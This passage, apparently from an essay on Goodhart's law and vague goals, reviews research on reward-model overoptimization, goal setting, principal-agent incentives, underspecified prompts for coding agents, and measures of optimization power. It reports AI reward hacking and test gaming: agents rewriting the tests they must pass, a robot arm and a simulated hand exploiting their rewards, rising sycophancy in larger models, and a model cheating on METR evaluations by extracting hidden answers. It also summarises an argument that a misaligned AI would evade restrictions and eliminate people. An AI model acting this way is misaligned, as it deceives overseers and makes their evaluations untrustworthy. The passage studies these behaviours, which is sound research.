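Researchers have measured this turning point in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the proxy, and checking it at every stage would require many new human judgements.

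Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the people with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model. That model labeled the data for training the proxy reward models, and could then score any answer. The researchers optimized against each proxy separately with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

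They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the original. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward from reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. For best-of-$n$ the curve was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Both rise, peak and then fall. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to the starting level at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance. If $\alpha$ were 2 and $\beta$ were 1, for example, the gold reward would peak at a divergence of about 7 and all of the gain would be gone by about 55.

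*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also reports that larger language models gained less from the optimization but reached their peak at about the same divergence. Penalizing divergence during training, a common precaution, did not measurably improve the gold reward achievable at a given divergence.

The fall in Gao's curve is surprising if reward models' errors are thin-tailed and independent of true value, because Kwa and colleagues prove that true value would then keep rising as the penalty on divergence shrinks. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 passages written by a Llama model looked roughly normal, and a search for sequences with extreme scores found none extreme enough to matter. The results on random text were less clear. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the fall is that errors depend on true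 value, so answers that exploit the reward model also tend to be bad. They have not shown this, and they allow that the 2022 reward models may have had heavier tails.

If a future reward model did have heavy-tailed errors, a limit on divergence would offer little protection. With the same $1/x^3$ tail, a system could behave as before except for one answer in 100,000, which would score above a million. Such answers would average 1.5 million and raise the average score by about 15, but the divergence would be only about 0.0003. The system's ordinary answers would be no better. Capping the reward prevents this, but causes a different problem where real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

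### What later studies of language models found

The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

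Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters played the humans and compared up to 300,000 pairs of answers. Proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from those comparisons. With $N$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in gold reward was roughly proportional to

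$$\sqrt{\min\{\log N, K\}}.$$

This formula fitted the results with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. It implies that the allowed divergence should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. More data also brings sharply diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by about 35%, and doubling the gain possible with 1,000 would take about a trillion. Similarly, in the hotel example, a list a hundred times longer raised the winner's true value by only half.

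In both this experiment and Gao's, the "true" reward is another model's score. The curves show how an optimized system's outputs drift away from what that model scores highly, and people may start to rate those outputs worse earlier or later than the curves suggest.

Larger models do not reliably avoid the problem. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion, but that more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more than less capable ones. In one family of image-reading models, a measure of sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3% between the 7-billion and 72-billion versions, while reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

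Scores that a program can check leave gaps too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases where models guess a correct answer and then invent the reasoning, or where coding agents rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass. The survey defines the gap between goal and proxy as $G - M$, the reverse of $\xi$. It notes that the failure rarely looks like a collapse. The answers keep scoring well, so a developer who watches only the proxy would not notice when performance on the goal peaks and starts to fall.

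### Would almost any goal be fatal in the limit?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, formulate a much stronger claim, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. It states that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true. Their aim is to work out what kind of model could test an argument for it, which runs as follows:

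1. People cannot specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. A system with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take apart almost anything for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also resist, which gives the system a reason to remove them first.
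4. Restrictions would not hold a powerful enough system. It could act through people, build other systems, dismantle the restrictions or do something nobody foresaw.

A model that could test this argument must represent each of its steps. Concepts such as harm cannot be basic elements of the model, so one with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" would not work. The AI system in the model must be able to modify or dismantle nearly everything, and some outcomes must represent extinction. The model must also allow at least one way around restrictions, such as other agents that react flexibly, copies of the system, or restrictions that are themselves part of the world. Finally, its designers must have tried to make it resemble reality.

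A proof also requires that experts can find nearly optimal strategies in the model and show that they are nearly optimal. Simple decision problems and some kinds of poker meet this requirement but lack most of the other features. The real world has those features, but experts can't find and verify nearly optimal strategies in it. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists.

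The additive model cannot test the claim because it doesn't include people who could be killed or anything that could be dismantled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model includes competition for resources, but it takes the features people care about as given and has no restrictions for a system to evade. The results on tails show that the first step proves little by itself, because optimizing an imperfect proxy harder can keep improving outcomes indefinitely. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second and fourth steps. The claim also concerns only the limit of optimization and includes no estimate of how much optimization would be too much.

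### Do trained systems optimize that hard?

Real training never reaches that limit. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, examine what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that a trained model actually achieves the best possible result on its objective. Three kinds of error separate the two:

- Approximation error: no model of the chosen size can represent the ideal solution exactly.
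- Estimation error: training uses a finite sample of situations, which may differ from those the system will meet.
- Optimization error: training stops before it finds the best model for that sample.

None of these can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, and in practice none is.

Maier and colleagues argue that Goodhart's law is more of a worry when a system falls short of its objective, even though such a system has not pushed the proxy to an extreme. In their view, training adds a second gap, between the objective and what the model learned, to the gap between the objective and what its designer wanted. Because nobody can tell in advance where further optimization starts to do harm, they want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems.

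The three errors do not all have the same effect. Optimization error can be useful, since a developer would stay near the peak of Gao's curve by stopping early. Estimation error can change what a system learns to do without making it less capable. Maier and colleagues mention models that learn to recognize insects partly by the leaves behind them, and more training on the same photographs would make the models rely on the leaves more.

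The case for a limit is stronger than the case that harm is the likely result. Maier and colleagues call a strong Goodhart effect, in which harder optimization does harm, plausibly the default, because the gap between the stated objective and the real goal is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. But the theorems describe benign, weak and strong cases without showing how common each one is, and Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of only two reward models. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had a gold standard to check against, which real tasks usually lack.

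## Do people and AI systems perform better when the goal is more precise?

The optimizers in the models above always push their objective as far as they can, but how hard people try depends partly on how the goal is worded. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed 35 years of research on this in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002).

In a typical experiment, people do a simple task such as listing uses for a common object. The experimenters give some people a specific and difficult goal, such as a number of uses that few people reach, and tell the others to do their best. Those given the goal usually perform better. Locke and Latham cite meta-analyses (studies that pool many experiments) in which the difference ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with such a goal does better than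 66% to 79% of the people told to do their best.

Latham and a colleague reported in 1975 that drivers at a logging company were loading their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight. After the company gave them a goal of 94%, loads rose to around 90%. The study followed the same drivers over time without a comparison group, so the goal may not explain the whole increase.

Locke and Latham suggest that goals direct attention towards the task, increase effort, make people persist longer and prompt them to look for better methods. The goal "do your best" has no outside standard, so each person decides what counts as good enough, and many different results can satisfy it.

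### Is it the precision or the difficulty?

These experiments change two things at once, because the goal is both more specific and harder than "do your best". A goal of listing four uses for a brick is precise, but it might lead people to stop at four.

Locke and three colleagues separated the effects of goal difficulty and goal specificity in 1989. They found that harder goals raised performance, while more specific goals mainly made people's results more alike. The large effects in the reviews are therefore mostly evidence that harder goals improve performance. Precision still matters because setting a demanding target requires saying what the target is.

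The benefit also depends on the person and the task. Locke and Latham report that goals work best when people are committed to them and can see their own progress. The effect is smaller on complex tasks, where effort helps less without a good strategy, and it can reverse while people are still learning. Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman found in 1989 that performance goals could hold back trainees who had just started an air traffic control simulation. They suggested that thinking about the target used attention the trainees needed to learn the task.

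A precise goal can help even on a complicated task if the goal is to learn. In a 1996 experiment by Dawn Winters and Latham, students drew up class schedules under complicated rules. They did best when their goal was to find a set number of strategies rather than complete a set number of schedules.

### What a narrow goal crowds out

*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argued that managers prescribe specific goals too freely. One of its cases is the Ford Pinto, a car meant to weigh less than 2,000 pounds and cost less than $2,000. Ford met these goals, but the car's fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Another is the retailer Sears, which gave its car mechanics an hourly sales target in the 1990s. Mechanics met it by overcharging customers and selling them repairs they did not need.

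Experiments support part of this argument. In a 1990 study, students proofread a text that contained errors of grammar and content. Those asked to correct the grammar were less likely to fix the content than those told to do their best. In a 2004 study by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and a colleague, people made words from sets of letters and scored their own work. Those with a specific target overstated their results more often than those without one, especially when they had narrowly missed it. They did so even when reaching the target earned them no money.

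Locke and Latham replied the same year that *Goals Gone Wild* relied on anecdotes and ignored most of the evidence. They blamed the scandals on badly chosen goals and bad management, and pointed out that their own work had already described many of the pitfalls.

They are right that a few famous failures can't show how often goals do harm. But both sides agree that specific goals strongly affect what people do, which is why a badly chosen one can be damaging. Telling managers to choose better goals helps only if they can name and measure what they care about. Ford could have added a crash test to its list, but a school that wants pupils to be curious has a harder problem, because curiosity is hard to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991).

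### The teacher with two tasks

Holmström and Milgrom ask what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Suppose a teacher spends $t_1$ hours a week preparing pupils for tests and $t_2$ hours encouraging their curiosity. She enjoys both, but both are tiring, and more time on one makes the other more tiring as well. The school can see only test scores, so it pays her a bonus worth $\alpha$ for each hour of test preparation. She chooses her hours to maximize

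$$6t_1 + 6t_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2 + \alpha t_1.$$

At the best choice, a little more time on either task would add nothing to this total. That gives two conditions:

$$t_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2 = 6 + \alpha, \qquad t_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1 = 6.$$

The condition for curiosity contains $t_1$ but not the bonus, so each extra hour of test preparation takes half an hour away from curiosity. Suppose pupils need both, so that the value of her teaching is $t_1 \times t_2$.

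| Bonus $\alpha$ | Hours on tests | Hours on curiosity | Value of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the teacher works longer in total and curiosity suffers little. Once the bonus exceeds 1.5, every increase raises the time she spends on tests and lowers the value of her teaching. Her own enjoyment protects curiosity for a while, but the optimizers in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model had no such protection.

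In Holmström and Milgrom's most extreme case, the teacher cares only about her total hours, not how she divides them. With a fixed salary, she is willing to divide them as the school asks. With any bonus for test scores, however small, she spends all of them on tests. If the school also needs her to do work that tests don't measure, it should pay her a fixed salary and offer no bonus. This could explain why many employment contracts contain weaker incentives than one would expect from a simple theory of motivation.

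### What language models fill in for themselves

In the studies of AI systems described below, precision matters because it gives the model information. None of these studies tests whether a difficult target makes a model try harder.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks for language models: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In the main comparison, each prompt stated ten of the requirements, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20. They used short programs for some checks and language models, which agreed with human judges 95.6% of the time, for the rest.

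Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which answers met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The features omitted from the traveller's booking request were left to chance, but the model met many of the requirements omitted here by default.

The models reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in certain circumstances, such as warning about the weather. A traveller who asks for an itinerary will probably get a tidy one, but it may not mention the rainy season unless she asks.

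The models' guesses about unstated requirements could also change with an update. When OpenAI replaced one version of its model GPT-4o with another in 2024, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim if the prompt had not asked for this. Across the updates that Yang and colleagues studied, performance was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% on unstated requirements as on stated ones. Testing a vague prompt is therefore a less reliable way to predict how it will work after an update than testing a precise one.

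### Coding agents with half the instructions

Missing information can do more harm in programming, because one wrong assumption may make the whole program fail. Several studies have tested coding agents, language models that can read and edit files and run programs.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 500 problems reported in open-source software, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a popular but flawed benchmark. Each agent worked from the full report, a shortened version, or the shortened version plus the chance to question a simulated user who had the full one. Every model solved more problems when it could ask questions than with the shortened report alone, with gains of up to 74%. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance, but Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

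The agents asked questions only when the researchers told them to, and most were poor at distinguishing complete reports from incomplete ones. But the shortened reports may exaggerate the problem, because GPT-4o wrote them and often removed the error messages and code that people tend to include even in vague reports.

A newer test uses paid work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent could question a simulated client before starting but not afterwards. A task counted as a success only if the software passed every test. Two models attempted all the tasks under three conditions:

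| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed about half to three fifths of the gap. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the nine models that could ask questions, at 67%. Some of the missing requirements were details such as how to start the program and what form its input should take. A program that did something useful could fail the tests by getting one of these details wrong, which probably helps explain why scores were so low without questions.

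The right-hand column also shows that precision has limits. With nothing left out, GPT-5.6 Luna still failed 25% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash failed 29%. Some agents also misunderstood what they were told. When the researchers asked them afterwards about requirements the client had fully explained, the agents got 2.8% to 6.4% wrong, depending on the model.

Asking the user questions works only if the user knows the answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, studied cases where the user doesn't. In their main example, an online shop's payments keep timing out, and the owner asks for a feature that retries them. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a feature that simply retries them will charge customers twice. The owner has not noticed this, but an agent could discover it by reading the records.

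The benchmark contains 64 tasks of this sort, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's files or by running its programs. The initial instruction never covers more than two of the five. Eight leading models did 53 to 67 percentage points worse with these instructions than with complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, completed 64% of tasks with full instructions and 11% with partial ones. It reached 30% after four attempts, with the simulated user describing what had gone wrong each time. Kimi K3 recovered much more, from 22% to 59%, against 75% with full instructions.

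The agents met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first attempt when Liu and colleagues told them to use the instruction as evidence about what the user needed, rather than to follow it literally. But of 100 failed attempts that the researchers examined, 21 failed mainly because the agent found the problem with a check and never fixed it.

The size of these losses reflects the design of the tasks. The researchers removed at least three requirements from every instruction and counted success only if the agent met all five. Measured by individual requirements, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 89% to 49%, a smaller but still large drop. The researchers also examined 100 records of real people working with coding agents. In 56, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have been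 worked out from the project.

More precise instructions made little difference to models that could not do the tasks anyway. Gemma 4 31B completed 1.6% of tasks with full instructions and none with partial ones. Similarly, harder goals stop improving performance once people reach the limits of their ability.

### When more instructions don't help

Stating every requirement in a prompt doesn't ensure that models meet them all. Yang and colleagues also found that when a prompt stated one requirement at a time, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19 together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

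If failures were independent, a model that met each of 19 requirements 98.7% of the time would meet all of them in about 78% of its answers. At 85%, it would meet all of them in only about 5%. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, but when every requirement is essential, small losses on each can still add up to a large loss overall.

Some of the 19 requirements conflicted, such as requests for different kinds of formatting. Models met others less often as the list grew, even without any obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples when asked fell by 81.3%. Automatically searching for which requirements to state raised average accuracy by 3.8% and made prompts more than 40% shorter, partly by dropping requirements that the model already met by default.

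Other researchers have found similar declines with longer lists. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring the answer to include a particular keyword. The strongest models performed well up to a point and then declined more sharply. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) argues that earlier experiments often confused the number of rules with their difficulty, because longer lists can also contain harder rules. This objection applies less to the keyword experiment, whose rules were all of one kind, but fitting 500 keywords into an answer is still a harder writing task than fitting in ten.

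Extra rules may even make a model worse at the underlying task, as *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports.

Agents can also follow extra instructions without performing much better. Many programmers keep a file in each project that gives coding agents general guidance on its layout, tools and conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents with and without such files. Files written by a language model lowered success rates by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on another, while files written by the project's own developers raised them by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. The agents followed the guidance, which led them to explore and test more, and costs rose by over 20% on average.

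*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable improvement in correctness on three Python projects, but it could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points.

These results are consistent with the large losses from missing requirements. In the tasks that came with developers' files, Gloaguen and colleagues had already used a language model to turn each request into a detailed description of what the software should do, so a general guide to the project had few gaps left to fill. The tests also checked whether the software worked, so they would mostly miss other benefits, such as code that follows the team's preferred style. Together, the studies suggest that an instruction helps when it supplies something the model would otherwise get wrong, and that its length is a poor measure of its precision.

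### Rules that pull in different directions

AI developers face a version of this problem on a much larger scale. Some write a specification, a long document of principles and rules for how a model should behave, and use it in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that such documents do not settle.

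Researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that each put two reasonable values in conflict. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. A model can't fully do what the user asks and also be honest about the uncertainty. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and the researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

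Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. The judges were three language models, including OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five being checked. All five models failed on 1.1% of a random sample of requests and on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed. The rate rose with the level of disagreement, from 0.7% to 9.7%. The researchers traced many of these failures to the specification. Some of its principles contradicted each other in particular cases, and elsewhere it allowed very different answers without specifying which was better.

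The judges also disagreed about what the specification required. Each pair gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and overall agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some of the reported violations could therefore be mistakes by the judges. The requests were also designed to cause conflict, so the violation rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

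The study supports the claim that long, detailed specifications still leave a lot open, but it did not compare a vague specification with a more precise one. Adding a rule for each hard case might settle those cases or create new conflicts with the existing rules. Everyday instructions rarely include even the prohibitions that a specification contains.

### Robots that have to find out what was meant

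A robot can sometimes make up for a vague instruction by looking around. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) gave a four-legged robot instructions such as "locate the barrel with the hazardous content". The robot did not know where the barrels were or what the hazard was. Their system, CLUE, uses a language model to guess what might be relevant, sends the robot to check, and revises the plan after each observation. In the barrel task, the robot found two barrels under tarpaulins, removed the covers and read the warning signs.

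Given vague instructions, CLUE completed 13 of 15 tasks. The same robot completed 14 with step-by-step instructions, while a planner that worked from the vague instructions but never revised its first plan completed only three. CLUE took about 1.3 times as long as the robot with step-by-step instructions and needed nearly twice as many actions.

Since the researchers ran each task only once, the difference between 13 and 14 could easily be due to chance. The gap between 13 and 3 is much more convincing, and it suggests that being able to check a guess can make up for much of the missing detail when the answer can be found in the surroundings. Checking doesn't always reveal what the speaker meant, however. When asked for something to carry a robot outside, CLUE suggested a packing box instead of a cart.

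A robot that learns by trial and error needs a precise objective before training starts. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ARPG, in which a group of language models fills in what an instruction leaves out. From "make the humanoid walk forward without falling", ARPG produced a direction, a 16-second time limit and a height below which the robot counts as having fallen. It also wrote a reward function that gives credit for forward progress and stability and subtracts points for drifting sideways.

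The paper reports that ARPG produced working policies in simulation more often than systems that wrote everything in one step. But the person who typed the instruction did not choose the time limit or the penalty for drifting. The finished objective is precise because language models guessed the details that the person left out. ARPG records each choice in a form that people can read and change, so an expert who notices a bad guess could correct it before training begins.

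## Can a system be called effective if its goal is vague?

A success rate shows how often a system met its goal, but not how often it would have done so by chance. The traveller's request for a cheap double room near the river fits one in eight of the states her booking program can describe, so a program that chose among them at random would satisfy it about once in eight tries.

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* scores a result by how few outcomes are at least as good. If $\Omega$ is the set of possible outcomes and $x$ is the one a system achieved, its optimization power in bits is

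$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{\,y \in \Omega : y \text{ is at least as good as } x\,\}|}{|\Omega|}.$$

When a goal only sets a condition, all outcomes that meet it count as equally good. Every room that meets the traveller's request, including the one above the nightclub, therefore scores $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

Three bits is weak evidence of skill. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the program picks at random and that it always finds what she asks for. One success moves the odds from even to eight to one in favor of skill. Ten successes on ten separate trips would provide 30 bits, because random picking would succeed all ten times only once in about a billion ($8^{10}$) attempts.

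This holds only if the trips are independent and somebody counts the failures. A program that found one suitable hotel by chance and kept rebooking it has succeeded only once. A program that picks at random has a 74% chance of at least one success in ten trips, so a single success chosen from ten reports means very little. Eight successes out of ten would amount to about 19 bits.

We can therefore still show that a system with a vague goal is effective, but we need more trials. Ten rooms would give thirty bits, enough to show that the program reliably finds cheap double beds near the river, but all ten could still be noisy.

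A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objects to treating the score itself as a measure of evidence. The evidence depends on how likely the actual result is with and without an optimizer. If any real optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a result worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though luck would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

### Resources, defaults and the size of the gain

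The formula doesn't include time or money. A program that checks every possible result will eventually find the best one and get the highest score, even if its method is crude. Commenters on *How to measure optimisation power*, a forum post, argued about whether this ruins the measure. One replied that the score depends on the outcome a system actually achieves, so a machine that somebody will smash in a year scores nothing if its search takes longer. Another pointed out that the same search would then score differently depending on whether it ran for ten minutes or ten years.

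They can both be right if the score measures a particular program running on particular hardware with a fixed deadline. Suppose the booking program tries one random state per second and can recognise a success. On average, it needs eight seconds to meet the traveller's three-part request, but over an hour to get all 12 features right. With a ten-minute limit, it would find a fully acceptable room only about 14% of the time.

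Wealth raises a similar problem, since a rich person can achieve unlikely things without being clever. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits earned in a single field. His post defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which takes account of the resources used and of performance on different kinds of task. The traveller may not care whether skill or money got her the room, but someone deciding whether to use the program elsewhere would.

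The score also depends on how the program describes the world, because the counts do. Using default probabilities instead of counts helps with this too. If 80% of the rooms she might ordinarily get meet her request, a success scores only about a third of a bit. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* worried that anyone who knew how a program worked would expect it to succeed, and so would have to say it wasn't optimizing. Another replied that the score compares the outcome with what would happen without an optimizer, so knowing how the program works makes its success less surprising but doesn't lower the score.

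However, default probabilities don't measure effort. If one button produced the best possible world and another produced a taco, pressing the first would earn a far higher score, even though both would be equally easy to press.

Bits also don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* notes that a machine's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include the size of the gain by using utilities. In one version, adding a terrible outcome that could never occur changed the score. In another, doubling every utility doubled the score, even though the preferences were the same. The paper finds no version that avoids both faults.

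### Choosing the goal afterwards

These scores assume that somebody chose the goal before seeing the result. Suppose the program books a single room for £200 in the wrong town. An admirer could claim that this was exactly what it was trying to do. If $h^*$ is everything that actually happened, the utility function

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

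makes the program's behaviour perfect. With 20 yes-or-no features, the exact result would also earn 20 bits, the highest possible score. A stone lying on the ground maximizes a utility function of the same kind. This is the triviality problem. If any goal is allowed, every system is fully effective.

Searching for the goal that a system serves best doesn't solve the problem of vague goals. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* suggested scoring a system against all possible goals and taking the highest score, but noticed that this method would assign everyone the goal of making sure that the laws of physics hold, and give everyone a perfect score.

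Requiring consistent preferences doesn't help much either. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximizing some utility function. One axiom, for example, requires a person who prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ to prefer $a$ to $c$. Neth points out that the axioms don't restrict which function this is, so an AI system that obeyed them could still kill everyone.

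Yudkowsky argues that a goal must save more bits in describing the results than it takes to state. If 30 coin flips give a random-looking sequence, saying that a mind wanted that exact sequence takes 30 bits and saves 30, so it gains nothing. A goal does gain something if it can be stated briefly and keeps predicting new results.

The booking program shows how vagueness affects this. Suppose everyone knows how many of the 20 features the program's goal fixes, but not which ones or what values they should take. Stating the goal takes some bits once, and each trip that meets it then saves some.

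| Features the goal fixes | Bits to state it | Bits saved per successful trip | Successful trips needed for a net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | 28.9 | 12 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |

The admirer's claim fixes all 20 features, so it is no shorter than a description of the first trip, and it fails on the second unless all 20 features repeat. The vaguer goals are shorter to state but need more trips to justify them. These lengths depend on the language used to describe the features, so the exact number of trips is only a rough guide.

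Yudkowsky adds the condition that no description without goals is better. For a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is enough. A goal is more useful for describing a system that reaches the same kind of result by different routes. If the program's usual hotel closed and it booked a cheap double bed at another hotel by the river, we could have predicted this from its goal but not from a record of its past bookings.

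### Measuring goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2024. By their definition, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimizes that function predicts its behaviour well. Rajcic and Søgaard explain this with a mouse in a maze, which scores highest if it always turns towards the cheese and lowest if it turns at random.

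A low score can mean that the mouse doesn't want cheese or that it can't find any. Tom Everitt and colleagues separated these two explanations in a 2025 study of language models. They estimated a model's abilities using controlled tasks, worked out the best result it could achieve with those abilities, and compared its actual performance with that result.

Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera instead looked inside the system. They trained classifiers to distinguish the internal activity of models trained with sparse rewards from that of models trained with frequent rewards. They assumed that sparse rewards make a model more goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave recognisable traces. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and tried to identify the task from each network's weights, but their classifiers did no better than chance. The test was limited because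 the networks were very simple and other classifiers might have succeeded. It also used the networks' weights rather than the internal activity that Xu and Rivera studied.

The objection about precision applies to both approaches. A tennis player who wins in straight sets may have wanted to win, to win by a wide margin or to win within two hours. A measure can give all three goals a high score. Even if a match let us distinguish between these goals, more specific versions of them would remain possible.

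Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score describes how well a model fits a system. Their argument does rule out identifying a single true goal from behaviour. But anyone using the same model can check how well a stated goal predicts the mouse's turns. That is enough to call a system effective at that goal, provided nobody claims to have discovered exactly what the system wants. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them.

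### One result, two verdicts

People can disagree about whether a system succeeded even when its goal was fixed in advance. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), written for the AI company DeepMind, describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm earned reward for how high the red block's bottom face was while the arm was not touching the block. It flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

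Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Two people can agree on every fact about what the arm did and still judge the flip differently. Someone testing a learning algorithm would see a good sign, because the algorithm found a clever way to earn reward, while someone who wants the blocks stacked would see a failure.

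A fuller objective would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. But unexpected solutions are sometimes what people want. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised human experts with a move that proved pivotal in a game of Go against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped block at opposite ends of a spectrum, and say they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. These two cases are easy to judge only because everyone knows what it means to win at Go or stack blocks.

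Human judges can miss the difference too. In another experiment, people watching through a camera rewarded a simulated hand for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

### How good is a model that cheats?

In June 2026, the choice between these verdicts changed one model's score more than twentyfold. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected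 answer.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

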